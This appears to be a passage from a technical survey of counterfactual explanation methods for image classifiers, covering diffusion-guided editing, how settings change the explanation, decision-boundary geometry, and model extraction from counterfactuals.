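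$$\sum_i L_{\text{class}}(x_i) + \lambda\sum_i\bigl(\lVert x - x_i\rVert_1 + \gamma\lVert\delta_i\rVert_1\bigr) + \mu\, L_{\text{similar}}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$$

The first term penalises missing the target class. The second adds up the absolute changes to the pixels and to the latent coordinates, which favours changing few coordinates. The third penalises changes that point in similar directions, so that the images don't all show the same edit.

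Rodríguez and colleagues wanted varied counterfactuals because many are trivial. Adding a smile to change a smile classifier's prediction gives a correct counterfactual, but it won't help an engineer find a fault. One version of DiVE estimates how strongly each latent coordinate affects the classifier, groups the coordinates that act together, and lets each counterfactual change only one group. If one group controls the smile, the other counterfactuals have to change the prediction in some other way.

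Rodríguez and colleagues counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's decision but a separately trained network still assigned the original class. For a classifier of whether a face is young, this version of DiVE produced non-trivial counterfactuals 51% of the time, compared with 5% for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier GAN method. Much of the gain came from the disentangled coordinates. When they gave an older autoencoder method the same kind of latent space, its rate rose from 19% to 35%. These counterfactuals are good for finding weaknesses in a classifier, but they are not the ones nearest to the original image. A feature that can flip the class when the main one can't be changed may also matter little in ordinary decisions.

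DiVE can also understate a bias. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a smile classifier on portraits in which the men smiled and the women didn't. When they searched for counterfactuals that the classifier would call "smiling", 89% of the results were male, so the direction of the bias was clear. But only 22% of the edits changed the person's apparent gender, while they estimated the classifier's actual bias at 75%.

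Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues object in *STEEX* that DiVE's autoencoder hardly works beyond small images with one centred subject. They wanted to explain classifiers of street scenes, such as one that decides whether a car may move forward. Their generator takes a map that labels every pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on, and a separate latent code for each category. The search keeps the map fixed and changes only the codes, so the scene retains its layout. A user can also limit the edit to certain categories, for example to see how the traffic lights would have to change for the decision to become "stop". The result shows a change that is sufficient to alter the decision, but not that the classifier normally relies on the traffic lights.

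STEEX keeps the layout fixed, so it can change how a car looks but not where it is. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with a generator that builds each scene from 40 "blobs", which it learns to match to objects without labels. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a separate code for its appearance. The search can move an object, restyle it or remove it by reducing its size to zero. The distance is a sum of absolute changes over all the blobs, which encourages the search to alter only a few objects.

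In one street scene, the classifier predicted that the car could go left. OCTET reversed the prediction by moving the parked cars on the left closer. When Zemni and colleagues restricted the edit to one yellow car, moving it further left also reversed the prediction, as did adding a double line to the road. The original prediction therefore depended on the absence of these obstacles.

A newer method in *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* combines separate codes for objects with a diffusion model.

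### Features the generator cannot vary

All these methods can only show changes that their source of edits can supply. An explanation that takes regions from a second photograph can't include a feature missing from that photograph, and one that uses a generator can't include a feature that the generator is unable to vary, however much the classifier depends on it.

The watermark that Delzer and Bender planted shows how this could mislead someone. Suppose a smile classifier relies on both the watermark and the mouth, and an engineer explains it with a GAN trained on unmarked portraits. The classifier's gradient may be largest in the corner with the watermark, but no column of $J$ produces a watermark, so $JJ^T$ removes that part of the gradient. The search can still flip the class by changing the mouth. The engineer sees a realistic counterfactual with a different mouth and concludes that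 the classifier works as intended.

One partial check is to compare the classifier's scores for the original image and the generator's reconstruction. If the classifier relies on a watermark that the reconstruction omits, the score should shift before any edit is made. Zemni and colleagues build a related safeguard into OCTET by choosing a reconstruction that also matches the original in the classifier's internal features. But if the original has no watermark, the two scores may agree even though adding a watermark would have flipped the class.

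A flow can reproduce any image exactly, including the watermark. But if its training portraits had no watermarks, changing the watermark moves the image off the data manifold the flow learned, and $JJ^T$ suppresses the change but doesn't remove it. Sixt and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the same network as classifier and generator.

A generator can help reveal a classifier's bias even when the two were trained on different pictures. Rodríguez and colleagues trained DiVE's autoencoder on some letters of the alphabet and used it to explain a classifier of other letters. The classifier had learned to associate each letter with certain fonts. DiVE still found non-trivial counterfactuals, presumably because fonts vary in similar ways across letters.

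In *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) did not use a pretrained generator, partly because privacy rules can make training images unavailable. Their program produces the counterfactual with an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking pictures, and keeps the classifier's internal features close to those of the original. These constraints were not enough, as one search returned a picture with missing pixels that the classifier still placed in the target class. They therefore added a penalty for images on which the classifier was likely to be wrong. One version estimates this with a small additional network that must be trained together with the classifier, so it cannot be used with a classifier that was trained without one.

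## Guiding a diffusion model with the classifier

Since 2022, most new methods for making counterfactual images have taken their edits from a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. To train one, a program adds random noise to photographs and teaches a network to predict the noise. If $x_0$ is a photograph and $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, the noisy version at step $t$ is

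$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ starts close to 1 and falls almost to 0 by the last step, when nothing of the photograph remains visible. Generation runs the other way. Starting from pure noise, the program removes part of the noise that the network predicts, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats this until only a clean picture remains.

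### The shared algorithm

A counterfactual has to resemble the original image, so the program starts from the original with some noise added, which covers the fine details but leaves the layout. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, whose method goes by the name DVCE, divides the noising into 200 steps and starts from the 100th. The program then denoises the image step by step. At each step it also pushes the image a little towards the target class and pulls it back towards the original:

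$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \Sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\Bigl[C_c \log p(y\mid \hat x_t) - C_d\, d(x,\hat x_t)\Bigr] + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is the target class, and $\hat x_t$ is an estimate of the clean image computed from the noisy image $x_t$. The diffusion model supplies $\mu_t$, the point it would move to without guidance, and $\Sigma_t$, the variance of the noise added at that step. The weights $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the strength of the classifier guidance and the distance penalty.

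The formula rests on Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\nabla \log p(x'\mid y) = \nabla \log p(x') + \nabla \log p(y\mid x')$$

The first term on the right points towards more realistic images. A diffusion model has in effect learned this direction, because removing noise makes an image more realistic. The classifier supplies the second term. With the weights and the penalty included, the program roughly draws an image $x'$ with a probability proportional to

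$$p(x')\;\cdot\;p(y\mid x')^{\,C_c}\;\cdot\;e^{-C_d\,d(x,x')}$$

The three factors correspond to the manifold, class and distance parts of the original optimisation problem, but the method draws a random sample instead of finding a minimum. Two runs with different noise therefore give different images, and neither is necessarily the nearest counterfactual. The DVCE paper adds that the step formula is an approximation, and that the effect of this approximation on the result is unclear when both a classifier and a distance penalty are used.

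### Getting useful gradients from noisy images

At every step, the formula uses $\hat x_t$, an estimate of the clean image, because an ordinary classifier has learned only from clean photographs and its gradient for a half-noised portrait is unreliable. Researchers who want a diffusion model to generate a chosen class can train a special classifier on noisy images, but a counterfactual made that way would explain the special classifier instead of the one under study.

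Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced DiME in 2022. At each step, it runs the rest of the denoising without guidance, gives the finished picture to the classifier, and applies the resulting gradient to the noisy image. A search that starts at step 60 therefore needs 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 given by Oueslati and colleagues. If the class doesn't flip, DiME tries again with a larger classifier weight. In results collected in *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), DiME flips 97.2% of smile classifications on CelebA.

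FastDiME, from 2024, replaces the inner denoising run with a single calculation. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of the true noise, gives

$$\hat x_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This takes much less computation, but it magnifies the network's mistakes when there is a lot of noise. Suppose the network gets the noise in one pixel wrong by 0.1. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the estimate of the clean pixel is off by 0.1 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.075. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.04, it is off by 0.49, about a quarter of the whole range when pixel values run from −1 to 1. Even a perfect network would give a blurry estimate, because the formula returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image.

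FastDiME reaches a flip rate of 99.0% on the same smile task, but it also changes other parts of DiME. Guo and colleagues tested the one-step estimate while changing little else, and the flip rate fell from 97.2% to 55.2%. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the flip rate to 100% but produced visible artefacts.

A diffusion model can keep the image clean and still produce an adversarial example if the classifier's gradient is mostly meaningless noise, as it tends to be for ordinary classifiers. In the DVCE experiments, a diffusion model guided by the ordinary network Swin changed a picture of a ladybird so that its probability for "weevil" reached 0.99, with hardly any visible change.

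DVCE therefore brings in a second classifier, one that adversarial training has made robust. Let $v$ be the ordinary classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust one's. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the program follows $w$. Otherwise it uses the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. Since $u$ lies only 30° from $v$, a small step along it still raises the ordinary classifier's probability for the target class. With angles of 15° or less, the edits often lacked recognisable features of that class.

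The robust classifier may contribute more than this small angle suggests. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions, so $u$ would typically be 0.87 parts $v$ and 0.5 parts $w$. The ladybird example shows that $v$ alone can produce almost nothing visible, so much of what a viewer sees probably comes from $w$. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* supports this, reporting that DVCE's pictures looked very similar to pictures made with the robust classifier alone. DVCE's developers, however, found that swapping in a different robust classifier changed the results no more than changing the random noise did. But robust classifiers may all favour similar features, in which case the swap would make little difference even if those features had nothing to do with the ordinary classifier.

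DVCE flipped 99.6% of classifications by ResNet-50, a standard network, in a broad ImageNet test. On one hard pair of classes, zebra and sorrel (a reddish-brown horse), it flipped only 57.8%. A batch of six images took five minutes on a single graphics processor.

ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues published in 2023, starts from an adversarial attack instead. Before each classification, it adds noise to the candidate image and removes it with the diffusion model, and it computes the gradient through all of these steps. Denoising removes faint patterns, so only changes that survive it can affect the classification, and these are more likely to be recognisable. ACE then finds the regions where the result differs most from the original and restores the rest. Its edits are small. The version that measures distance by absolute changes flipped 97.6% of smile classifications on CelebA, but only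 47.0% of classifications between zebra and sorrel.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) moves the search into the latent space of an autoencoder. One version uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and needs no training on the classifier's dataset. The paper uses this version to edit images of faces, pets and flowers.

LDCE also has its own way of cleaning up the classifier's gradient. A text-guided diffusion model can predict the noise with or without a prompt, such as the name of the target class, and the difference between the two predictions points towards that class. At each position in the latent grid, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the gradient, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle is too large.

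For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this filter made the images more realistic. Their FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, fell from 21.7 to 14.0. But the flip rate also fell, from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter removes whatever the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, which could include a shortcut the classifier relies on, such as a watermark. The LDCE paper acknowledges that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but notes that the filter adds no features of its own, unlike DVCE's robust classifier, and that a run with different noise may keep what another run lost.

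### Confining the edit

Even a realistic counterfactual is hard to interpret if its changes are spread across the whole image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The edit had changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, and any of these changes might have caused the new label.

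RCSB fixes a region in advance and regenerates only what is inside it. It uses a generative model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, so everything around the region stays free of noise and the classifier always receives a partly real image. The content of the region is still noisy at first, and guiding the model with gradients computed from this noisy content worked badly, with an FID of 46.4. Computing them from a one-step estimate of the clean content instead reduced the FID to 27.5. Smoothing the gradients over successive steps, rescaling them, and starting from a partly noised version of the original content reduced it further to 16.1.

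By default, RCSB chooses the region with a saliency method, adding up the importance of the pixels in each cell of a grid and keeping the highest-scoring cells. When it could change 10% of the image, RCSB flipped 94.7% of ResNet-50's classifications between zebra and sorrel, and at 30% it flipped 99.7%. A user can also draw the region by hand. In one photograph of a cat, giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring was enough to change the classification to "tiger".

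Sobieski and colleagues argue that a viewer can now be certain what the new prediction depends on, which is true in the sense that nothing outside the region changed. But when they replaced the chosen regions with random shapes covering 10–20% of the picture, RCSB still flipped 87.6% of the zebra and sorrel classifications. Editing a region can therefore be enough to change the class even if that region mattered little to the original classification. They also acknowledge that their explanations don't show how interactions between objects affect the decision.

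A fixed region can fit badly once the image inside it begins to change. MaskDiME recomputes the region at every denoising step, using the classifier's gradient on the current clean estimate. For smiles, it keeps the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and replaces the rest with those from a noised copy of the original. A second, smaller region determines which edits appear in the clean image passed to the classifier at the next step. Without this restriction, the clean image moves so close to the target class that the gradient becomes small and the penalties dominate.

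MaskDiME flipped every smile classification in the CelebA test and ran more than 30 times faster than DiME. It also flipped 99.7% of classifications between zebra and sorrel, but Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can misplace the edited region when a classifier has many classes.

Zeng and colleagues designed FiRe to address a different weakness, one found in methods that denoise gradually. These methods make their first edits under heavy noise, when edits are hard to confine, and their last edits when the image can no longer change much. FiRe keeps the noise at one intermediate level and updates the same noisy image up to 15 times. After each update, a separately trained network produces a clean image in a single step. FiRe can edit the same region again in later updates, so a half-finished smile can still be completed.

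FiRe made 1,000 CelebA counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, or 0.38 seconds each, about a third of the time MaskDiME needed. This doesn't include training the extra network, which took 20.4 hours on four processors for CelebA. On CelebA-HQ without masks, the flip rate was 95.2% with the noise fixed and 90.3% when the same network worked through falling noise levels. Fixed noise also concentrated the edits more around the mouth.

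From the same research group, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, return to latent space and treat the conflict between the classifier and the generator directly. Their generator is a flow-matching model, which at each moment gives a direction $v$ in which to move the latent image. The classifier gives another direction, $u$. When the two oppose each other, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part parallel to $v$ and a part perpendicular to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

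$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, then $\beta$ is 0.2 and 80% of the opposing part remains. If the cosine is −0.5 or lower, none remains. On average, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part, depending on the task. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, keeping all of it gave a flip rate of 99.7% but changed an average of 2.16 facial attributes per portrait. Removing all of it lowered the flip rate to 95.6% and the average to 1.63 attributes. Adjusting the amount removed, as CLEAR does, gave a flip rate of 99.6% and an average of 1.30 attributes.

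An autoencoder slightly alters everything it reconstructs, so CLEAR finishes by copying back the original pixels outside the edited region. It ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME.

The table combines results from the FiRe and CLEAR papers. The smile results are for a DenseNet-121 classifier on CelebA-HQ, and the zebra and sorrel results are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The ACE row is for the version that uses absolute changes, and the LDCE row is for the text-guided version.

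| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: attributes changed | Zebra and sorrel: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 2.63 | 0.0% |
| FastDiME | – | – | 14.0% |
| DVCE | – | – | 57.8% |
| ACE | 95.0% | 1.56 | 47.0% |
| LDCE | – | 2.44 | 81.0% |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 1.22 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 1.41 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.22 | – |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 1.30 | 99.9% |

Flip rates on faces are now so high that they hardly distinguish the methods. Those on the harder ImageNet pair still do, and DiME and FastDiME failed on it almost completely. Later papers copied many of these figures from earlier ones without rerunning the older methods, so small differences mean little.

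C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, gives the classifier a smaller role. Their diffusion model contains a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", each with a value between 0 and 1. To make a counterfactual, a user changes a concept's value, for example "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model denoises the image using the new value. A classifier's gradient determines only where the edit may appear.

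On CelebA, C-VCE had a flip rate of 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for a latent version of DVCE. Its images stayed closer to the originals, with an average absolute change of 0.0156 compared with 0.0227. It also avoided the glowing teeth that the other method sometimes produced.

The two methods differed far more when the task was to add a beard to a woman's portrait, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The latent version of DVCE flipped the beard classification in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues see C-VCE's low rate as a result of staying faithful to the data, since the forced beards looked pasted on. But it is a serious gap for someone studying the classifier, because the classifier did respond to beards on women and C-VCE almost never showed it.

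### How the settings change the explanation

In all these methods, the counterfactual can depend on the method's settings as well as on the classifier and the image. The noise level is one of the most important settings because it determines which features the generator can redraw.

FiRe mixes the original image and random noise in the proportions $1-t$ and $t$. If a feature covers $N$ pixel values and shifts each by $c$, it stands out from the noise by a factor of

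$$c\,\sqrt{N}\;\frac{1-t}{t}$$

Suppose a wrinkle covers 25 values and shifts each by 0.1, while the shape of the mouth covers 400 and shifts each by 0.3. At $t = 0.2$ the factors are 2 for the wrinkle and 24 for the mouth. Both are still visible, so the generator tends to reproduce them unless the classifier's guidance is strong. At $t = 0.4$ the factors are 0.75 and 9, so the wrinkle is lost in the noise. At $t = 0.8$ even the mouth has a factor of only 1.5, and the generator has to fill in much of the face by itself.

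The experiments with FiRe on CelebA-HQ mostly fit this pattern. At a noise level of $t = 0.2$, the flip rate was only 87.3%. It was 99.9% at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the average number of attributes changed rose from 1.22 to 1.78 and then 2.20. A viewer would see more differences between the two portraits at the higher noise levels and might conclude that the classifier used more features. The lowest noise level changed the most attributes, an average of 3.16, possibly because FiRe strengthens its guidance as a search goes on.

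*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* varied the starting point for the same photographs. A photograph of a Siamese cat reached a probability of 0.99 for "Egyptian cat" when the search started halfway through the noising process, but only 0.76 when it started a quarter of the way through.

The penalty weight can even decide which feature the counterfactual shows. Take a smiling portrait with two possible edits, equally realistic. One flattens the mouth, lies at a distance of 10 from the original and gives "not smiling" a probability of 0.95. The other only changes the shading of the cheeks, lies at a distance of 4 and gives a probability of 0.60. Under the three-factor formula for the random draw, the first edit is more likely than the second by a factor of

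$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.60}\right)^{C_c} e^{-6\,C_d}$$

With $C_c = 10$ and $C_d = 0.5$, this comes to about 4.9, and most runs would change the mouth. Doubling $C_d$ to 1, with the same portrait and classifier, reduces it to about 0.25, and most runs would change the cheeks instead. Both edits are valid counterfactuals, but someone who saw only one would name the feature it changed as the reason for the classification.

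The random noise also affects the result, more in some methods than in others. Guo and colleagues ran three methods five times each on the same CelebA portraits, changing only the noise, and measured how different the results looked (their perceptual distance). The average was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. They attribute DiME's greater variation largely to irrelevant changes in the background.

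Researchers often choose these settings by eye. Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of MaskDiME's guidance by looking at the images, and DVCE uses a penalty weight of 0.15 because it kept the images both realistic and close to the originals. Choosing settings this way doesn't test whether the edited feature is the one the classifier normally uses.

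## What a counterfactual reveals about the decision boundary

Anyone with access to the classifier can confirm that it puts the original image in one class and the altered image in another, whatever method and settings produced the counterfactual. This alone supports some conclusions about the decision boundary, but others hold only if the counterfactual is the nearest one to the original image, which image methods can rarely guarantee.

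### Crossing and distance

Let $f$ be the score for "smiling" minus the score for "not smiling". It is positive for a smiling portrait $x$, negative for its counterfactual $x'$ and zero on the boundary. Neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so every continuous path from $x$ to $x'$ must pass through a point where $f$ is zero, and therefore cross the boundary.

The simplest path blends one image gradually into the other. To find a point where the path crosses the decision boundary, a program classifies the image at the midpoint, keeps the half of the path whose two ends have different classes, and repeats. Ten rounds locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the path's length. The image at that point may look like a double exposure. A path through a generative model's latent space can keep the intermediate images realistic, but it generally crosses the boundary at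 a different point. With more than two classes, a path may pass through a third class on the way to the target.

Because the straight line between the two images contains a crossing, the boundary can't be further from the original than the counterfactual is:

$$\text{distance}(x, \text{boundary}) \le \lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The two distances are equal only if the search found the true minimum, and otherwise they can differ greatly. In the linear portrait example, an invisible change of length 1.3 reached the boundary, while a realistic counterfactual that reshapes the mouth might be 20 away from the original image. A distance of 20 is a correct upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but it is about 15 times the true value and would be a poor guide to how easily the classification can change.

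If a counterfactual is exactly the nearest one, every input closer to the original must have the original's class, as Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) point out in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*. An approximate counterfactual does not guarantee this, because the search may have missed a closer one. Ruling that out requires knowledge of the classifier itself. For instance, if $f$ can never change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the boundary is at least $|f(x)|/L$ away.

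### The direction of the edit

An exact counterfactual also shows which way the boundary faces, if the distance is Euclidean and the boundary is smooth at the counterfactual. Dissanayake and Dutta prove this by drawing a ball around the original with the nearest counterfactual on its surface. No part of the boundary can lie inside the ball, since it would be closer to the original than the nearest counterfactual is. The ball and the boundary therefore touch without crossing and share a tangent plane. The line from the original to the counterfactual is a radius of the ball, so it meets that plane at a right angle.

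This perpendicular direction, called the boundary's normal, is the direction in which the score changes fastest at that point. Its components therefore show how strongly each feature affects the score there relative to the others.

The result can fail for images because pixel values have limits. If the nearest counterfactual turns some pixels completely black, the edit may not be perpendicular to the boundary. Edits made with generative models also generally aren't perpendicular to it, even when the search works perfectly, because these models filter the classifier's gradient.

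### Several correct explanations of one classifier

A classifier with two features makes these facts concrete. Let its score be

$$f(a, b) = 3a + 4b - 10$$

and let the input be $(4, 2)$, which scores 10. The weights $(3, 4)$ have length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the boundary is $10/5 = 2$ away, and the nearest point on it is

$$(4, 2) - \tfrac{10}{25}\,(3, 4) = (2.8,\; 0.4)$$

According to this counterfactual, $a$ would have to fall by 1.2 and $b$ by 1.6.

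If the search instead minimises the sum of absolute changes, the solution changes only $b$, by 2.5, because a unit change in $b$ moves the score by 4 and a unit change in $a$ moves it by only 3. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show that, under this distance, a linear classifier always has a nearest counterfactual that changes only the feature with the largest weight.

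| What the search minimises | Counterfactual | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (2.8, 0.4) | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (4, −0.5) | 0 | −2.5 |
| Largest single change | (2.57, 0.57) | −1.43 | −1.43 |
| Sum of absolute changes, with $b$ counted double | (0.67, 2) | −3.33 | 0 |

The rescaled distance that Wachter and colleagues suggested can produce the bottom row. If $b$ typically varies half as much as $a$, a change in $b$ counts twice as much as an equal change in $a$, and the nearest counterfactual changes only $a$. All four counterfactuals are correct, and each is the nearest under its own measure. A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged can still influence the classifier.

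A similar choice arises in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), which discusses a blond-hair classifier trained on portraits where blond hair often occurs with heavy makeup and being female. An edit perpendicular to the boundary, made in a large vision model's internal representation of the image, changes hair colour, makeup and apparent gender together. The researchers prefer separate edits, each along a direction that corresponds to one recognisable feature. These are easier to interpret, but they lose the information that the perpendicular edit gives, in principle, about how the classifier weighs the features against each other.

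### How much of the boundary one counterfactual fixes

Suppose someone knows only that the two-feature classifier is linear and that $(2.8, 0.4)$ is the exact Euclidean counterfactual for $(4, 2)$. The edit is proportional to $(3, 4)$, so the boundary has the form $3a + 4b = c$. It passes through $(2.8, 0.4)$, so $c = 10$. A single counterfactual therefore determines the entire boundary, and the original's class shows which class lies on each side. Otto and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features and any distance that is smooth in the way Euclidean distance is.

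The boundary doesn't determine the scores. A classifier with the score $30a + 40b - 100$ has the same boundary but assigns much more extreme probabilities. If we also know the original input's score, we can work out the scale. The score falls by 10 over a distance of 2, which is 5 per unit, the length of $(3, 4)$.

The counterfactual $(4, -0.5)$, which minimises the sum of absolute changes, is much less informative. It gives one point on the boundary and shows that the weight on $b$ is at least as large as the weight on $a$. Otto and colleagues' procedure for this distance normally needs one more query than there are features. For a linear classifier of 224-by-224-pixel colour images, that would be 150,529 counterfactuals instead of one.

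Image classifiers are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. A common component of neural networks, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same ReLUs stay at zero, the network's score is a linear function of the input. The network thus divides the input space into regions, each with its own linear formula, and its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. An exact Euclidean counterfactual fixes the piece on which it lies. (Networks with smoother components have curved boundaries, and there it fixes only the tangent plane at one point.)

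Adding one ReLU to the example shows what can go wrong beyond that piece:

$$f(a, b) = 3a + 4b - 10 - 8\max(0,\; b - 3)$$

At $(4, 2)$ the new term is zero, so the score, the distance and the nearest counterfactual are unchanged. When $b$ is above 3, the formula becomes $3a - 4b + 14$. At $(4, 6)$ this gives a score of 2 and a boundary 0.4 away, and the nearest counterfactual, $(3.76, 6.32)$, has a higher value of $b$ than the input. Extending the result from $(4, 2)$ would instead predict a score of 26 and a boundary 5.2 away, reached by lowering both features.

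The counterfactual for $(4, 2)$ is exact in both versions. It describes the whole boundary in the linear version but only one piece of it in the other, so the classifier's nonlinearity makes the counterfactual local. The counterfactual does not show where that piece ends.

### Rebuilding a classifier from many counterfactuals

If each counterfactual locates one piece of the decision boundary, enough of them should reveal all of it. Security researchers have studied how many are needed, because a company that explains its model's decisions by giving counterfactuals might allow a competitor to copy the model.

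Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study how counterfactuals can be used to copy a model. They requested counterfactuals from small neural networks, then trained new networks on the inputs and counterfactuals, each labelled with the class the original network gave it. The original networks predicted income from 11 attributes, reoffending from 8 and credit default from 23. After 1,000 queries, the copies agreed with the originals for 94–95% of people in the income data, 92–94% in the reoffending data and 98–99% in the credit data. Agreement on the income data was only 84–86% when the researchers drew the queries at random, without knowing what real people's records looked like.

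Copies trained without counterfactuals did worse, even with several times as many queries. On the income data, a copy trained on 8,059 labelled records reached 81% agreement. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of counterfactuals. The income copy trained without them predicted people's true incomes with 76% accuracy, about the same as assigning everyone to the lower income group. On the credit data, the copy trained without them was no better than predicting that nobody defaults. Counterfactuals supply equal numbers of examples from both classes, so some of the improvement may come from this balance rather than from information about the boundary.

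Dissanayake and Dutta found that treating counterfactuals as ordinary training examples shifts the copy's boundary, especially if the company explains only rejections. Training tends to keep a network's boundary some distance from its examples, but a counterfactual lies close to the boundary of the network being copied. Their remedy penalizes the copy only when it gives a counterfactual a probability below about 0.5 for the new class. With 400 queries, this raised the copy's agreement with the original network from 91% to 94% on income, from 92% to 96% on reoffending and from 89% to 99% on credit default.

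They also derived how the number of queries depends on the classifier. For a ReLU network, they divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell. If the boundary passes through $k$ cells, and each contains the nearest counterfactual for at least a share $v$ of all inputs, then $n$ random queries recover the boundary with a probability of at least

$$1 - k(1 - v)^n$$

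With 100 cells and a share of 1%, 757 queries are enough for a probability of 95%. A more convoluted boundary needs more queries because it has more cells and smaller shares.

Some other models are easier to copy exactly. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives a method for reconstructing decision trees and models that combine many of them. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

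### From tables to images

These results don't carry over directly to images, partly because images have so many dimensions. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that for a smooth boundary enclosing a convex region, the share of inputs on which the copy is wrong falls in proportion to $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of features. Halving that share takes $2^{(d-1)/2}$ times as many queries, which is 32 times as many for 11 features and about $10^{118}$ times for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image.

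The second figure is too pessimistic for practical purposes because it includes errors on all possible arrays of pixels, while a copy needs to be right only on realistic images. In Dissanayake and Dutta's simulations, the error also fell faster than the formula predicts. Even so, success with a table of 11 columns is weak evidence that the same approach would work on photographs.

There is little direct evidence on how well image classifiers can be copied from counterfactuals. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. All the studies that copied models from counterfactuals used tabular data, while the image studies used gradients or heatmaps. For copying a network that reads handwritten digits, ten gradients were as useful as 1,000 class labels. But when an attacker with no training images copied a classifier of small colour photographs,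 reaching 81% accuracy took 2.5 million queries even with gradients.

An exact Euclidean counterfactual should be about as informative as a gradient, since it reveals the gradient's direction at the boundary. Image methods produce less informative counterfactuals, and an experiment by Dissanayake and Dutta suggests how much this could matter. They used 200 queries to copy a credit model. The copy agreed with the original 96% of the time when the counterfactuals were found by minimising Euclidean distance, but 82% of the time when they came from an autoencoder, the kind of method most similar to those for images. The autoencoder's counterfactuals often lay well beyond the boundary. Realism alone doesn't explain the drop, because agreement was also 96% when each counterfactual was the nearest real record from the other class.

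### Checking a local equation against true crossings

In *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) argue that a counterfactual can't describe a classifier even around a single input without an equation to support it. Their example is a loan applicant who earns $32,000 and would have been accepted at $35,000. The model might ignore salary until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if the applicant also enrolled in a business degree. The counterfactual is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how important salary is, how salary affects the score or how it interacts with education.

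An equation can be wrong too, and counterfactuals offer a way to test it. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, introduced a method called CLEAR that does this in three steps:

1. CLEAR changes one feature at a time, holding the others fixed, until the classifier's decision flips. This gives the true crossing for that feature.
2. It fits an equation to the classifier's outputs for about 200 artificial inputs, chosen to cover the space between the original and the boundary.
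3. It solves the equation for each crossing and compares the answer with the true one. The difference is the fidelity error.

In one example, a network estimated a patient's probability of having diabetes at 0.69. The equation implied that the patient's standardised glucose value would have to fall by 0.512 to reach the boundary. The fall actually needed was 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

Across five datasets, 39–80% of CLEAR's estimated crossings had an error below 0.25. The range was 12–30% for LIME, a popular method that fits a linear equation around an input but doesn't check it in this way. Adding the true crossings to the data used to fit CLEAR's equation raised its range to 55–99.8%, but this is a weaker test because the equation was fitted to the same crossings it was tested on.

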